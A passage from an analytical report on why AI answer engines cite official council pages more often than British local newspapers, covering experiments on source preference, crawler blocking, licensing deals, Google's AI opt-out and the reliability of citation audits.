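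In the home internet questions, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the providers' own websites, against 17% of Gemini's. If answer engines cite councils the way they cite broadband providers, Searchable's ChatGPT figures overstate how much Gemini favours official pages. But the difference disappeared in the software questions, where about half of every engine's citations went to the vendors, so the subject seems to matter as much as the engine.

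Applying these findings to British local news is an inference, because the questions were commercial and American. The researchers wrote them for companies that wanted to track their visibility. They tested two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, through developer interfaces that may not behave like the apps people use. The finding that ChatGPT cites only what it retrieves probably applies to local news too, because it held in both markets and follows from how the system works. The 32% figure is less secure. In the software market, retrieval explained 30% of the variation and page properties 10%, but with only 629 pages the difference could have been due to chance.

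### Tests of whether models favour official sources

A model that receives both a council page and a newspaper story may still give them different weight. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used made-up facts and sources to test whether the type of source matters by itself. The experiments covered 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from four families.

The researchers gave each model two tables about the same fictional person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two versions. They first gave no sources, then attributed each table to one, such as a civil registry in an invented town or an invented local newspaper. They measured how much this changed the probability the model gave to one version. For example, if a model gave a date a 50% probability without sources and 60%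 when the date was attributed to the registry, the change was 10 percentage points. Many models favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed all 7,440 pairs of tables in both orders.

Governments came first in the overall ranking, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both governments and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. The same number kept their ranking when they could also reply that the question had no answer. This preference for governments over newspapers would favour council websites.

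Among newspapers, most models were slightly more likely to pick one from the same place as the subject, and all were more likely to pick one with a larger circulation. On a story about Falkirk, for example, the *Falkirk Herald* would have a slight advantage for being local but a disadvantage against a national paper because of its smaller circulation.

The test is limited as a guide to citations because it only covers sources that contradict each other. A council and a newspaper rarely disagree about whether a committee approved forty flats, and when they agree, the model's choice of link could depend on something else. The models were also older and smaller than today's leading ones, and they answered with a single letter instead of writing a reply.

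Repeating text was also enough to overturn the models' preference for governments. When the researchers showed the same table twice under one social media user's name, all 13 models favoured it over a government source. When the table appeared once under two users' names, the models still favoured the government source.

This could matter for local news, where stories from the Local Democracy Reporting Service appear on several websites at once. Such a story might outweigh a single council page. But repetition could also favour the council's version of events when four newspapers print its press release with light editing, even if every link in the answer goes to a newspaper. The researchers did not test either situation.

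Names also matter between publishers of the same type. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content under different outlets' names and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured certain outlets, and those with strong preferences largely favoured the same ones. Telling the models to ignore the source mostly failed. But a name helped only if the model recognised it. One small OpenAI model preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on X. The real name of a new local newsletter may be just as unfamiliar to a model as that handle.

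*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found similar preferences in live web searches. Twelve models searched for products, hotels and academic papers, and the researchers compared results that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the list. Every model preferred some websites and avoided others, sometimes even when the preferred website had the worse result. When the worse of two results came from a preferred website and the better one from a website the model tended to avoid, a model that picked only one of them typically picked the worse one 68% of the time. When the better result came from the preferred website instead, the figure was 2%.

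Hiding the websites' names weakened the preference, and so did adding information missing from the results. Search results often show only a title and a few lines of text. If a newspaper's result shows only a vague headline and an invitation to subscribe, the model has little besides the name to judge it by.

Chen and Koudas found a weaker effect. They asked models to rank products and either showed or hid the names of the publishers that had written about them. For ChatGPT's model, showing the names changed the rankings only 1.3 times as much as repeating the same prompt did. For Gemini's, it changed them 1.6 times as much. Khan and colleagues' result probably differs mostly because the tasks were different. An outlet's name is a sensible clue to its journalistic standards, but it is little help in deciding which broadband router to recommend. A question about Mill Lane falls somewhere between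 those two cases.

Together, these experiments make it plausible that a model would favour a council over a newspaper with an equally good page, but none of them measured how large that effect is for citations in a consumer product. Researchers could test this fairly easily by taking a few hundred pairs of council pages and newspaper stories on the same decisions, swapping the names, and counting the links.

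### Covering named roads and individual applications

Chris Donnelly of Searchable told Press Gazette that ChatGPT sometimes searches for a named road or an application number, so it is up to local titles to cover more of these matters.

Chen and Koudas's data support the first half of this reasoning. They compared 4,513 pages that the engines had cited with 5,262 never cited pages from the same group of companies' websites. For each page, they measured how closely the best paragraph matched any of the questions in meaning. An improvement of one standard deviation, roughly the step from an average page to one better than five in six, multiplied the odds of being cited at all by 11.9. For a page with a 9% chance of ever being cited, that would raise the chance to 54%. A newspaper that has never written about Mill Lane has no paragraph that closely matches a question about it.

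But a close match did little to explain how often a page was cited. Taking into account the number of questions a page closely matched raised the explained share of the variation between a website's pages only from 4.9% to 5.9%. Among pages competing to answer the same question, the closeness of the match accounted for 0.6% of ChatGPT's choices and 2.8% of Gemini's, by a standard measure of fit. A page's record of earlier citations for that question accounted for 19.2% and 25.6%.

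Covering the Mill Lane application would therefore make the newspaper's story a candidate for citation, but would do little to get it chosen over the register entry, which matches the same searches and appeared weeks before the reporter filed. The story also cannot make up for this by appearing in answers to many other questions, because hardly anyone outside the neighbourhood will ask about Mill Lane.

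An easier version of the advice is to put the road, the town and the application number into stories the newspaper is already running. The invented reporter left out the number, which would have taken her a few seconds to add. The number doesn't have to go at the top, since on the pages Chen and Koudas studied, the paragraph that best matched the questions was typically a little under halfway down.

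Headlines may also matter in some engines. Gemini cited pages whose titles closely matched the query more often than other pages on the same website, but ChatGPT did not. "Council approves 40 flats on Mill Lane, Aldermouth" should therefore do better in Gemini than "Neighbours' fury as plans go through". But exact wording may matter less than Donnelly's example of an application number suggests, because ChatGPT's ranking followed the meaning of its searches more closely than their words.

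Publishers could easily take the advice too far. Google warns that making separate pages for every variation of a search, mainly to influence rankings or AI answers, breaks its spam policy. Reporting on a contested planning application plainly doesn't break that policy, but using software to turn every entry in the planning register into a thin article might, and those articles would add nothing to what the council already publishes. ChatGPT's searches also change so much from one run to the next that a page written to match one of them may not match the next day's.

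The usual tactics for increasing AI visibility did worse than matching. Across all websites in the study, pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18.1% more citations, but this was because well-cited websites used such blocks more often. Compared with other pages on the same website, they received 3.4% fewer, a difference small enough to be chance. A publisher who notices that the most-cited local titles cover individual roads could likewise be wrong to credit that coverage for the citations, since those titles may also be larger or better known.

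The advice still needs a direct test, and a publisher with several newsrooms could run one. It could pick 200 current planning applications that it would not otherwise cover, write about a random half, and ask the engines about all 200 a week later. If its newspapers appeared in 20 answers about the applications they covered and two about the others, the publisher could judge whether 100 extra stories were worth about 18 more appearances. If the newspapers' websites block the engines' crawlers, the difference might be close to zero whatever the stories contain.

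## How far crawler blocks and licensing deals explain missing outlets

A local newspaper may be missing from an answer because it does not allow the answer engine's crawler, the program that fetches web pages, to visit its site. Many news publishers now refuse AI companies' crawlers because they want payment for their journalism. Councils do not sell what they publish, so they have little reason to refuse. An engine that respected these choices would link to many council pages and few newspapers, even if its model was not biased towards either.

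### What a website can refuse

A website lists its rules for crawlers in a public text file called robots.txt. The file of an invented newspaper, the *Aldermouth Gazette*, might contain these rules:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

GPTBot collects text to train OpenAI's models. The slash stands for the whole site, so the first rule blocks GPTBot from every page. The second rule allows OAI-SearchBot, which builds the index that ChatGPT searches. The *Gazette*'s story about the Mill Lane flats could then appear in ChatGPT's answers, although OpenAI should not train on it.

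Other programs fetch a single page while the user waits for an answer. Akamai, which delivers and protects web traffic, calls these programs fetchers. OpenAI's fetcher is ChatGPT-User. Anthropic and Perplexity also have crawlers used only for search, which Emmons, writing for Akamai, lists as Claude-SearchBot and PerplexityBot.

According to OpenAI's crawler documentation, ChatGPT's search answers leave out sites that block OAI-SearchBot, apart from simple navigational links. A newspaper that blocks this crawler should therefore expect to lose its citations there, while one that blocks only training crawlers should keep them.

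Google gives publishers less choice over Gemini. Its ordinary crawler checks robots.txt for the name Google-Extended, and a site that refuses Google-Extended is kept out of both Gemini's training and Gemini's links. Google plans to adopt a shared robots.txt instruction in 2027 that would refuse training by several AI companies at once. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, Google will treat that instruction as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the file mentions Google-Extended separately. A small newspaper that only wanted to stay out of training could therefore disappear from Gemini's links without realising why.

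All of this depends on crawlers obeying robots.txt, and many do not. Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* cites a finding by Tollbit, which tracks AI bots, that 30% of AI bot scrapes in late 2025 violated robots.txt. In Digiday's *The transatlantic push to rein in stealth bots is gathering pace*, the chief executive of Reach, which owns the *Manchester Evening News*, says the company counted more than 100 million successful scrapes of its content in six months. But some companies scrape text to resell it, so a scraped story may never appear as a link.

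### How many publishers block

The most quoted figure, from a BuzzStream analysis cited in Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, is that 79% of top news publishers block at least one training crawler. It overstates how much blocking affects citations, since some of those publishers will have left search crawlers unblocked.

Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping services, covered 11,100 sites in its *State of Web Access 2026* (2026). Of these, 8.4% refused GPTBot, 4.3% refused ChatGPT-User and only 2.9% refused OAI-SearchBot. Newspapers block AI crawlers far more often than other sites do. Zyte found that 64% of them explicitly refuse at least one, while 10% explicitly welcome one.

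None of these counts separates out Britain's large regional groups. ElBermawy (2026) checked the robots.txt files of 105 American and British publishers for Goodie, a company that tracks how AI tools cite brands, but the findings published in *The New Readers* don't include which crawlers Newsquest, Reach or Iconic Media block. The files are public, so anyone could compile this information in an afternoon.

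In Searchable's results, Wales Online, which belongs to Reach, was the 18th most-cited news source in ChatGPT's answers, so ChatGPT must have been able to index the site or get its stories some other way. If Reach uses the same crawler rules for all its titles, a block cannot explain why its *Manchester Evening News* is missing from the top 20.

### What a block does to citations

The most detailed evidence on blocking concerns Google. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries on Google Search, AI Overviews and a Gemini model in December 2025. They compared the links for the 7,439 queries for which all three gave sources.

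The researchers measured the overlap between two lists of links by dividing the number of links that appeared on both by the number of distinct links across the two. The average was 0.18 for Google Search and AI Overviews, 0.16 for Google Search and Gemini, and 0.11 for AI Overviews and Gemini. Each list had about nine links, so a score of 0.18 means two lists shared about three links, and 0.11 means they shared about two. Random variation between runs explains only part of the low overlap, since two runs of the same query on AI Overviews scored 0.66. Ranking well in Google Search evidently helps less in AI Overviews than their shared index would suggest.

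Gemini never cited 21 well-known publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and the *New York Times*, although each appeared for at least 20 queries in both Google Search and AI Overviews. All 21 blocked Google-Extended, which probably also explains why the BBC was missing from Gemini's answers in IPPR's audit.

AI Overviews were also less likely than Google Search to cite sites that refuse Google-Extended, even after Grossman and colleagues allowed for the sites' popularity and subject. They found this surprising, because Google says the setting has no effect on AI Overviews. Publishers that refuse Google-Extended may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure, such as having stricter paywalls. The disadvantage isn't universal, since AI Overviews cited the *New York Times* more than Google Search did when the question was about an American politician.

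One of their results seems to contradict Searchable's. Both AI Overviews and Gemini were less likely than Google Search to cite government and educational websites. If that is also true of questions about British towns, someone who switched from AI back to ordinary Google results might see even more council pages. But the study did not include ChatGPT, and most of its queries were not about local affairs. The 1,000 local queries were largely searches for services, such as cheap restaurants nearby.

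For ChatGPT, the clearest case is again the *New York Times*, which blocks all 13 of the main AI crawlers in Goodie's audit. Goodie recorded 31 million citations between October 2025 and July 2026. ElBermawy reports how often each tool cited the newspaper, and the table shows the figures for the five tools that Searchable tested.

| Tool | Citations of the *New York Times* |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0 |
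| Gemini | 0 |
| AI Mode | 2,527 |
| Perplexity | 4,303 |
| AI Overviews | 8,007 |

The block thus worked completely in two of the tools Searchable tested and failed in the other three. AI Overviews and AI Mode draw on Google's search index, which the newspaper had not left. Perplexity's case is more disputed, because the internet company Cloudflare accused it of using undeclared crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers, a description Perplexity rejects. A much smaller test, HasData's *The AI Crawler Block Index*, also found that AI Mode cites sites that block AI crawlers. Its answers to ten queries cited 52 sites that HasData had already checked, and more than half of them refused at least one AI crawler.

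If blocks were the main reason for missing newspapers, this difference between the tools should make local titles much scarcer in ChatGPT and Gemini than in the other three. Searchable has the data to check this for all five but has published little beyond its ChatGPT results.

The *New York Times*'s block was also effective in Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, which Searchable did not test. Goodie recorded only one citation of the newspaper in Claude. Anthropic warns publishers in its crawler documentation that blocking its search crawler reduces their visibility, according to Search Engine Journal.

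### How an engine answers without the blocked story

An engine that cannot open a news story may still find the facts elsewhere. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, though not with British local news. On each of 14 days in February 2026, they had a model write 25 multiple-choice questions from that day's stories on each of six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. They then put all 2,100 questions to six chatbots with web search switched on.

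Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2%, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never cited it. The researchers attribute much of this difference to access. The BBC refuses AI crawlers in its robots.txt file and has threatened Perplexity with legal action, and the researchers suspect that Grok complies less strictly with such refusals.

Even so, GPT-5 chose the right answer 85.0% of the time and Claude 90.4%, usually by finding the same facts on other websites. The multiple-choice format inflated these scores somewhat. In a separate one-day check, scores fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

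Many outlets cover world news, but only one may cover a local story. If the *Aldermouth Gazette* blocks ChatGPT's search crawler, the remaining account of a vote on Mill Lane is probably the council's. ChatGPT can give the correct result from the minutes, but the reader has no sign that a fuller report exists. If there is no council page either, the answer may be wrong. Suzgun and colleagues traced 39% of the chatbots' errors to a failure to find relevant material, and these failures clustered around very local details and little-known names.

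### Licences and OpenAI's money for local news

A licence can get a publisher's work into an answer even when the publisher blocks the crawler. The Associated Press blocks all of OpenAI's crawlers, yet 80% of its citations in Goodie's data came from ChatGPT. The AP signed a licence with OpenAI in July 2023, and ElBermawy concludes that its stories reach ChatGPT through that agreement.

A licence does not guarantee citations, though. OpenAI's deal with Axel Springer covers two of its outlets, Business Insider and Politico. Business Insider came third among news publishers in Goodie's ranking, but Politico's share rounded to zero. Reuters, which has no OpenAI licence, came second.

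The largest comparison is the *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) by OtterlyAI and PressRanger, which sell software to marketing and public relations teams. They matched 129.3 million citations from June 2026 with 91 licensing deals. In ChatGPT, news pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal averaged 10.2 citations each, 48% more than the 6.9 for pages from publishers without any deal. Publishers with a Google or Perplexity deal had no such advantage in that company's own tools.

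Part of the 48% probably reflects which publishers get deals. In ChatGPT, publishers that had signed only with OpenAI received 112% more citations per page than unlicensed ones, but they also received 45% more on the other platforms, where the deal should make no difference. Dividing 2.12 by 1.45 leaves an advantage of about 46% specific to ChatGPT. The licence may have caused this advantage, or OpenAI may have signed publishers whose work already suited its product. OtterlyAI and PressRanger describe the link as an association.

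The comparison has two further problems as a guide to local news. It covers only pages that AI tools cited at least once, so it cannot show whether a licence helps a newspaper they have never cited get its first link. Also, 58.8% of licensed publishers' citations were to lists of best products, buying guides and reviews, and only 5.1% were to dated news articles.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT ranks sources using a number of factors meant to find reliable and relevant information, and that nobody can guarantee a top position. In its public explanation, OpenAI does not offer licensed publishers a reserved place. This is compatible with the Associated Press's results, because a licence could give ChatGPT access to stories it would otherwise have to leave out.

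OpenAI has also funded local journalism in the United States. In 2023 it gave $5 million and software credits to the American Journalism Project, which funds non-profit local newsrooms, so that they could experiment with AI tools. In 2025 it agreed to pay for Axios Local, a group of city newsletters, to expand into four more cities. Neither deal guarantees that ChatGPT will cite the newsrooms, but new reporters might help indirectly by producing more local stories for a search to find.

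### Opting out of Google's AI answers

Until this year, as Computer Weekly explains, a publisher could keep its stories out of AI Overviews only by also leaving ordinary Google results. Few local newspapers could do without those results. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority addressed this on 3 June in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Google must now let publishers withhold their content from its AI features and may not lower their ordinary search ranking if they do. It must also credit publishers clearly in AI answers and show them how users respond to their content there.

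Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026. Google had already opened an opt-out to websites worldwide on 31 August, according to Digiday's *As publishers await click data, Google's AI visibility push complicates the opt-out*. A single setting covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the summaries in Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles. Publishers had asked for a separate choice on each feature, but the CMA decided this would make the controls too complicated. By 3 March 2027, Google must also let publishers withhold individual pages. The *Gazette* could then withhold an investigation while leaving its match reports and event listings available.

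The opt-out gives publishers a choice, but both options have drawbacks. Google has warned that sites that opt out will receive no visits from its AI features (Thubron, *Google ordered to let publishers in UK opt out of AI search*). It has also reportedly threatened to exclude them from its pilot payment deals (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google*). Some publishers told the CMA that they could not opt out in practice because AI Overviews are now so prominent. The CMA promised to monitor this and, if necessary, to bring forward work on fair payment.

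Blocking other companies' crawlers may also reduce a publisher's traffic. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied publishers that blocked AI crawlers from mid-2023 onwards and, by ElBermawy's account, found that weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks. Reuters, which began blocking AI bots by default in May 2026, told Digiday that it had lost no traffic. But Reuters also sells news to other media and already had licensing deals. Search Engine Journal points out that AI companies may not negotiate with small publishers that block them.

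Local newspapers are in an especially weak position because answer engines can instead use the official pages that Searchable found ChatGPT citing. Google may have no substitute for a national newspaper's exclusive investigation, but if the *Gazette* withholds its report on Mill Lane, Google can still summarise the council's decision notice. If every newspaper in the county opted out together, the answers would lose much of their detail but still include the result of the vote.

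So far, few publishers seem ready to try the new opt-out control. Chris Dicker, the head of a small publishing company, told Digiday in November that "everyone is holding off" because publishers wanted to see how many clicks Google's AI features sent them. Google began releasing those figures on 1 December. In Digiday's *Google expands AI search click data to publishers globally*, the search consultant Barry Adams said he still did not expect opt-outs "on any meaningful scale". The control is therefore unlikely to explain much of what Searchable found in Google's search features in October.

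### How much of the local gap this could cover

Without blocks, ChatGPT would cite local news at a rate of roughly *c* / (1 − *b*), where *c* is its current rate and *b* is the share of local news coverage that it cannot use because of blocks. This assumes that it would cite the blocked coverage as often as the coverage it can already use.

The table applies this to both of Searchable's figures for the local press. The right-hand column is based on the milder reading of the study, in which 21.2% of ChatGPT's answers link to a local newspaper.

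| Share of local coverage blocked | 0.9% would become | 21.2% would become |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 1.2% | 27% |
| 35% | 1.4% | 33% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 53% |

The 22% is an estimate based on two of Zyte's results. Zyte found that 64% of newspapers block at least one AI crawler, and that about a third as many websites block OAI-SearchBot, ChatGPT's search crawler, as block GPTBot. If the same ratio holds for those newspapers, about a third of them block OAI-SearchBot. The other two rows show what would happen if Britain's three biggest local publishers, which own a little over 35% of outlets and have around 60% of the market, all blocked ChatGPT. Both of those rows are doubtful because Wales Online is in the top 20.

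If the 0.9% figure is right, blocks cannot be the main explanation, because they would have to cover more than 95% of local coverage to reduce a rate of 20% to 0.9%. Licensing would not make up the difference either, since a 48% increase would raise 0.9% to only 1.3%. On the milder reading, blocks could matter a good deal, and in the most extreme case they would hide more than half of the citations local newspapers might have had.

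In places with several outlets, the true effect is probably smaller than it appears in the table. If one newspaper blocks ChatGPT and its rival has the same story, the rival may get the link, and removing the block would only move the citation from the rival to the first newspaper. Blocks would still help to explain why ChatGPT aims one in seven of its searches at local news providers but seems to link to so few of them, because a search aimed at a newspaper that blocks the crawler should return nothing usable.

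Public bodies have far less reason than news outlets to refuse AI crawlers. A council saves staff time if ChatGPT tells residents when to put their bins out. Much government material, including the CMA's decision on Google, is also published under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone reuse it free of charge. Zyte's figures suggest that only 2–3% of sites explicitly block AI crawlers in other sectors that do not depend on selling text, such as transport and utilities. If councils and police forces block them at a similar rate, almost all of their pages are available to every engine.

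Blocks would then increase the official lead even if the model had no preference for official sources. If half of local coverage were blocked and no council pages were, an engine that chose at random from what it could read would double its ratio of council to newspaper citations. A doubling would explain very little of the 90-fold official lead implied by Searchable's 0.9% figure. With a figure of 21.2%, official sources lead by a factor of about four, and removing the blocks would cut that to about two.

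## What other citation counts show about local and regional outlets

Blocked crawlers help explain why a newspaper is missing from an answer, but not which sources appear instead. Other researchers have counted the links in AI answers about the United States, Australia, Latin America, Canada and Britain. Local or domestic outlets did badly in most of these audits, as they did in Searchable's. Public bodies replaced them in only some of the audits, while in others foreign broadcasters, national newspapers or even property blogs did.

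### Three cities in Florida

On 1 November 2024, when ChatGPT's search feature was new, Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, an American non-profit that supports journalism, asked it what was happening in St. Petersburg, Orlando and Miami. Poynter (2024) reported that he found no links to Florida's largest newspapers. ChatGPT linked instead to the *New York Post*, the *Sun*, *People* magazine and two property blogs, St. Pete Rising and Miami Condo Investments.

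Mahadevan pointed to OpenAI's licensing deals. The owners of all three national titles had signed one, while the *Tampa Bay Times* and the *Miami Herald* had not, and the *Orlando Sentinel* and the *South Florida Sun Sentinel* were suing OpenAI. In one reply, ChatGPT said it could not quote the *Sun Sentinel* because of the lawsuit. Only 32 of the first 100 links Mahadevan collected went to sites without a deal, including Wikipedia, blogs, local television stations and the Harris and Trump campaign sites.

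This was one person's test on one day, four days before a presidential election, and the 100 links also came from questions about national politics. Poynter owns the *Tampa Bay Times*, so it had an interest in the result. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute urged caution about such anecdotal accounts in the same article. Google may not have served local newspapers much better. Mahadevan found two local broadcasters among Google's results for the day's most popular searches, but the other outlets he listed were national. His account does not mention city or county websites.

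### Global questions put to Copilot in Sydney

Timothy Koskie's study of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, appeared in January 2026 but uses data from 2024, according to *AI platforms favour global media over Australian outlets, Sydney Uni study finds* (Birmingham, 2026). Koskie used seven news prompts that Copilot had suggested, without changing them. He ran them twice a day for 30 days from several computers in Sydney, according to notes on his conference talk (snurb.info, 2025). That schedule gives 420 summaries, close to the 434 he analysed.

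About a fifth of the responses linked to Australian media, according to the University of Sydney's *AI sidelines Australian journalism, new study finds* (2026). No Australian source appeared for three of the seven prompts. If Koskie ran the prompts equally often, about 35% of the responses to the other four had an Australian link. More than half of the most frequently linked websites were American.

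All seven prompts had a global focus. One asked for the day's top global news stories, and another for the week's major health or medical news. Neither gave Copilot a particular reason to cite an Australian newspaper, or any reason to cite a council, so it is unsurprising that it cited foreign media such as CNN and the BBC instead. The study therefore cannot show whether Copilot favours official sources on local matters.

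The Australian links went mostly to large organisations such as Nine and the ABC. Koskie told Birmingham that the *Illawarra Mercury*, a regional newspaper in Wollongong, was missing. Nobody had asked Microsoft's Copilot about Wollongong, so the omission is less serious than it would be in an answer about the city. His stronger objection is to the prompts, which Copilot itself suggested. Someone who only accepts those suggestions never asks about their own area.

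### Whether knowing the user's location would help

Koskie proposes that governments give AI companies an incentive to build geographical location into their tools, so that local outlets appear whatever the user types. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. His own data suggest that getting local outlets to appear would take more than telling the tool where the user is, because Copilot already had an Australian location for him.

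The closest thing to a test is *Web search in Latin America*, for which Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) wrote a question about each of 1,901 news events from April and May 2025 in nine Latin American countries. They put these questions to four language models with web search (from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity) and to three ordinary search engines. They set the user's location to either the country concerned or the United States, and wrote the question in either English or the country's main language. They then calculated the share of news outlets in each reply that were from the country where the event took place.

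When a user in the country wrote in its own language, 41.3% of the outlets from the search engines were domestic, so most were foreign even without a language model. The domestic share was lower for the models by between 3.6 percentage points (GPT-4o mini) and 11.6 points (Perplexity), or roughly a tenth to a quarter of the search engines' share.

Searchable's published results do not include this comparison with ordinary search. If British towns followed the same pattern, answer engines would be somewhat worsening a weakness that local newspapers already have in ordinary search, and returning to ordinary search would recover only part of what those newspapers have lost.

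Perplexity, which had the largest shortfall, was also the only model that did not seem to adapt its results to the user's location. That gives Koskie's proposal some support, though Perplexity differs from the others in many other ways. The three models that did adapt to location still returned a smaller domestic share than the average search engine. When Kerche and colleagues compared them with Google alone, which had the lowest domestic share of the three search engines, GPT-4o mini's shortfall was no longer statistically significant.

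In this study, "domestic" means from the same country as the event, so a São Paulo newspaper counts as domestic for an event in a small town on the Amazon. The study also excluded websites that were not news outlets, so its figures cannot show whether government pages displaced newspapers. The models it tested are now old, and some, such as GPT-4o mini, were small versions even at the time.

For three of the four models, the researchers counted every page the search returned, whether or not the model cited it, so the domestic outlets were already at a disadvantage in the search results. To act on Koskie's proposal, a company would probably have to change the searches or how they rank pages, since a model told to favour local sources can only choose among the pages it receives.

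### National news in Canada and Britain

For *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) of McGill University in Montreal picked 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets had published in February 2026. They asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about the subject of each article, using the companies' cheaper models with web search switched on. At least one Canadian news site was linked in 52% of the replies, with rates of 69% for Gemini, 66% for Claude, 45% for Grok and 29% for ChatGPT. Licensing deals probably don't explain these differences, because no Canadian news organisation had one comparable to those in the United States and Britain.

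The wording of the question strongly affected the results for two of the tools. When the researchers named the outlet and asked for citations, ChatGPT's rate doubled to 59% and Grok's rose to 91%, while Gemini's stayed at 69% and Claude's slipped to 64%. Audits that word their questions differently could therefore rank the four tools quite differently.

Bridgman and Owen also looked for regional newspapers, in a separate test with web search switched off. They gave the models short descriptions of 2,267 Canadian stories and recorded the sources the models mentioned. The regional newspapers that Postmedia publishes in Calgary, Edmonton, Ottawa and Vancouver were "essentially absent". However, all the stories came from national outlets, so the regional titles had little reason to appear, and the models were answering from memory, with no web pages to cite. The result is therefore only weak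 support for Searchable's similar finding.

The same test comes closer to the British result in what the models mentioned besides news. They cited non-news sources 2,249 times, mainly government bodies such as Statistics Canada and the Bank of Canada, along with polling firms. They named a news outlet as the source of a claim only 761 times, and Grok accounted for 95% of those. (They recommended outlets for further reading far more often, typically when they could not answer.)

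In Britain, IPPR tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and AI Overviews in October and November 2025, using 100 news questions that a Claude model generated at random. Tobitt (2026) reported in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands* that, on average, 34% of each tool's links to journalism went to a single outlet. That outlet was the *Guardian* for ChatGPT and Gemini, and the BBC for Perplexity and AI Overviews.

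In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, the media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen (2026) used these results to calculate the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration. The index adds up the squares of each outlet's percentage share, so a few large shares raise it quickly. Nielsen's threshold for a highly concentrated market is 2,000, and the BBC's 41% of AI Overviews' news links contributes 1,681 (41²) by itself. He found all four tools far more concentrated than any of the ways of reaching online news that he had measured in Britain in 2017, including search, social media and direct visits.

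Nielsen notes that the comparison is not like for like, because the 2017 data mostly tracked real people, while IPPR used invented questions. For local news, the index could also mislead in the other direction, by understating concentration. A tool that cited one newspaper in each of 100 towns would score very low, even though each resident would see only one newspaper.

### More government links during 2026

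None of these audits shows change over time. The best evidence on trends is *Generative Pulse* (2026), a series begun in July 2025 by Muck Rack, a company that sells public relations software. The May 2026 edition covered more than 25 million links from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in answers to questions about 17 industries. Journalism made up 27% of the links, and its share stayed between 25% and 27% in all three editions. Muck Rack took this to mean that the pattern did not depend on a particular model update.

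The pattern did not last, at least in ChatGPT, where the company's figures show journalism falling from 28.1% of citations in January 2026 to 22% in September. Over the same period, government and NGO websites made up a larger share of citations across the tools.

The company's commercial interest shows most clearly in its May announcement that "earned media" supplied 84% of AI citations, and that this vindicates the work of public relations teams. Its definition of earned media includes government websites, encyclopedias and academic research as well as journalism, so the 84% would not change if ChatGPT replaced every newspaper link with a link to a council. The falling share for journalism is more believable, since a company that helps its customers win press coverage gains little by reporting a decline.

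Data from another company, Meltwater, show a similar pattern. Its *AI search visibility report* (2026) analysed 88.6 million citations from eight AI tools in October 2026. ChatGPT's two most-cited websites were those of the US National Institutes of Health and the Food and Drug Administration. News and editorial sites received about 24% of ChatGPT's citations, close to the other company's 22% for September, though the two companies sort websites differently.

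The trend is therefore probably real, and it agrees with Ahrefs's finding that ChatGPT moved towards original sources between March and September. It is less certain that the trend applies to councils, because these companies track questions about industries and brands, and a medical research institute may gain citations for reasons irrelevant to a district council's planning register.

### Why the date of an audit matters

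Meltwater also recorded two abrupt drops in citations in October. Perplexity went from listing about 24 sources per answer to at most ten from around 6 October, and Gemini's average fell from about 9.8 links to 3.7 from 15 October. Searchable's results appeared on 22 October, but it is unclear whether its prompts were run before or after each change.

If an AI answer engine includes fewer links in each answer, the share of answers that cite a local newspaper can fall sharply even if each link is as likely as before to go to one. Suppose that one in every 50 links goes to a local newspaper and that each link is independent of the others. An answer with 24 links then has a 38% chance of including a local newspaper (1 − 0.98²⁴), and an answer with ten links has an 18% chance. Someone who looked only at the share of answers would conclude that local newspapers had lost about half their visibility,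 although they receive 2% of all links in both cases.

Large publishers have seen such swings too. In November, Crowe (2026) reported in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90%, even though their Google rankings had held steady.

### Why a single answer proves little

Links also change within a day. When Muck Rack repeated prompts on the same day, ChatGPT cited only 41% of the domains again. ChatGPT averages five citations per response in the company's data, so roughly two of the five websites would return. Chen and Koudas found even less overlap (15%), but they compared individual pages, so two different stories from one newspaper did not count as a match.

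A screenshot of an answer that doesn't cite the local newspaper is therefore weak evidence. If one answer in five cites the newspaper, a single answer will omit it 80% of the time, and ten answers in a row will all omit it about 11% of the time.

Comparing rarely cited outlets takes a much larger sample. In IPPR's audit of 100 questions, ChatGPT cited GB News in three answers, the *Sun* in one and the *Daily Mail* in none, and a second run could easily put them in a different order. The *Guardian*'s 58% is much more reliable, because chance alone would usually move it by no more than ten points either way.

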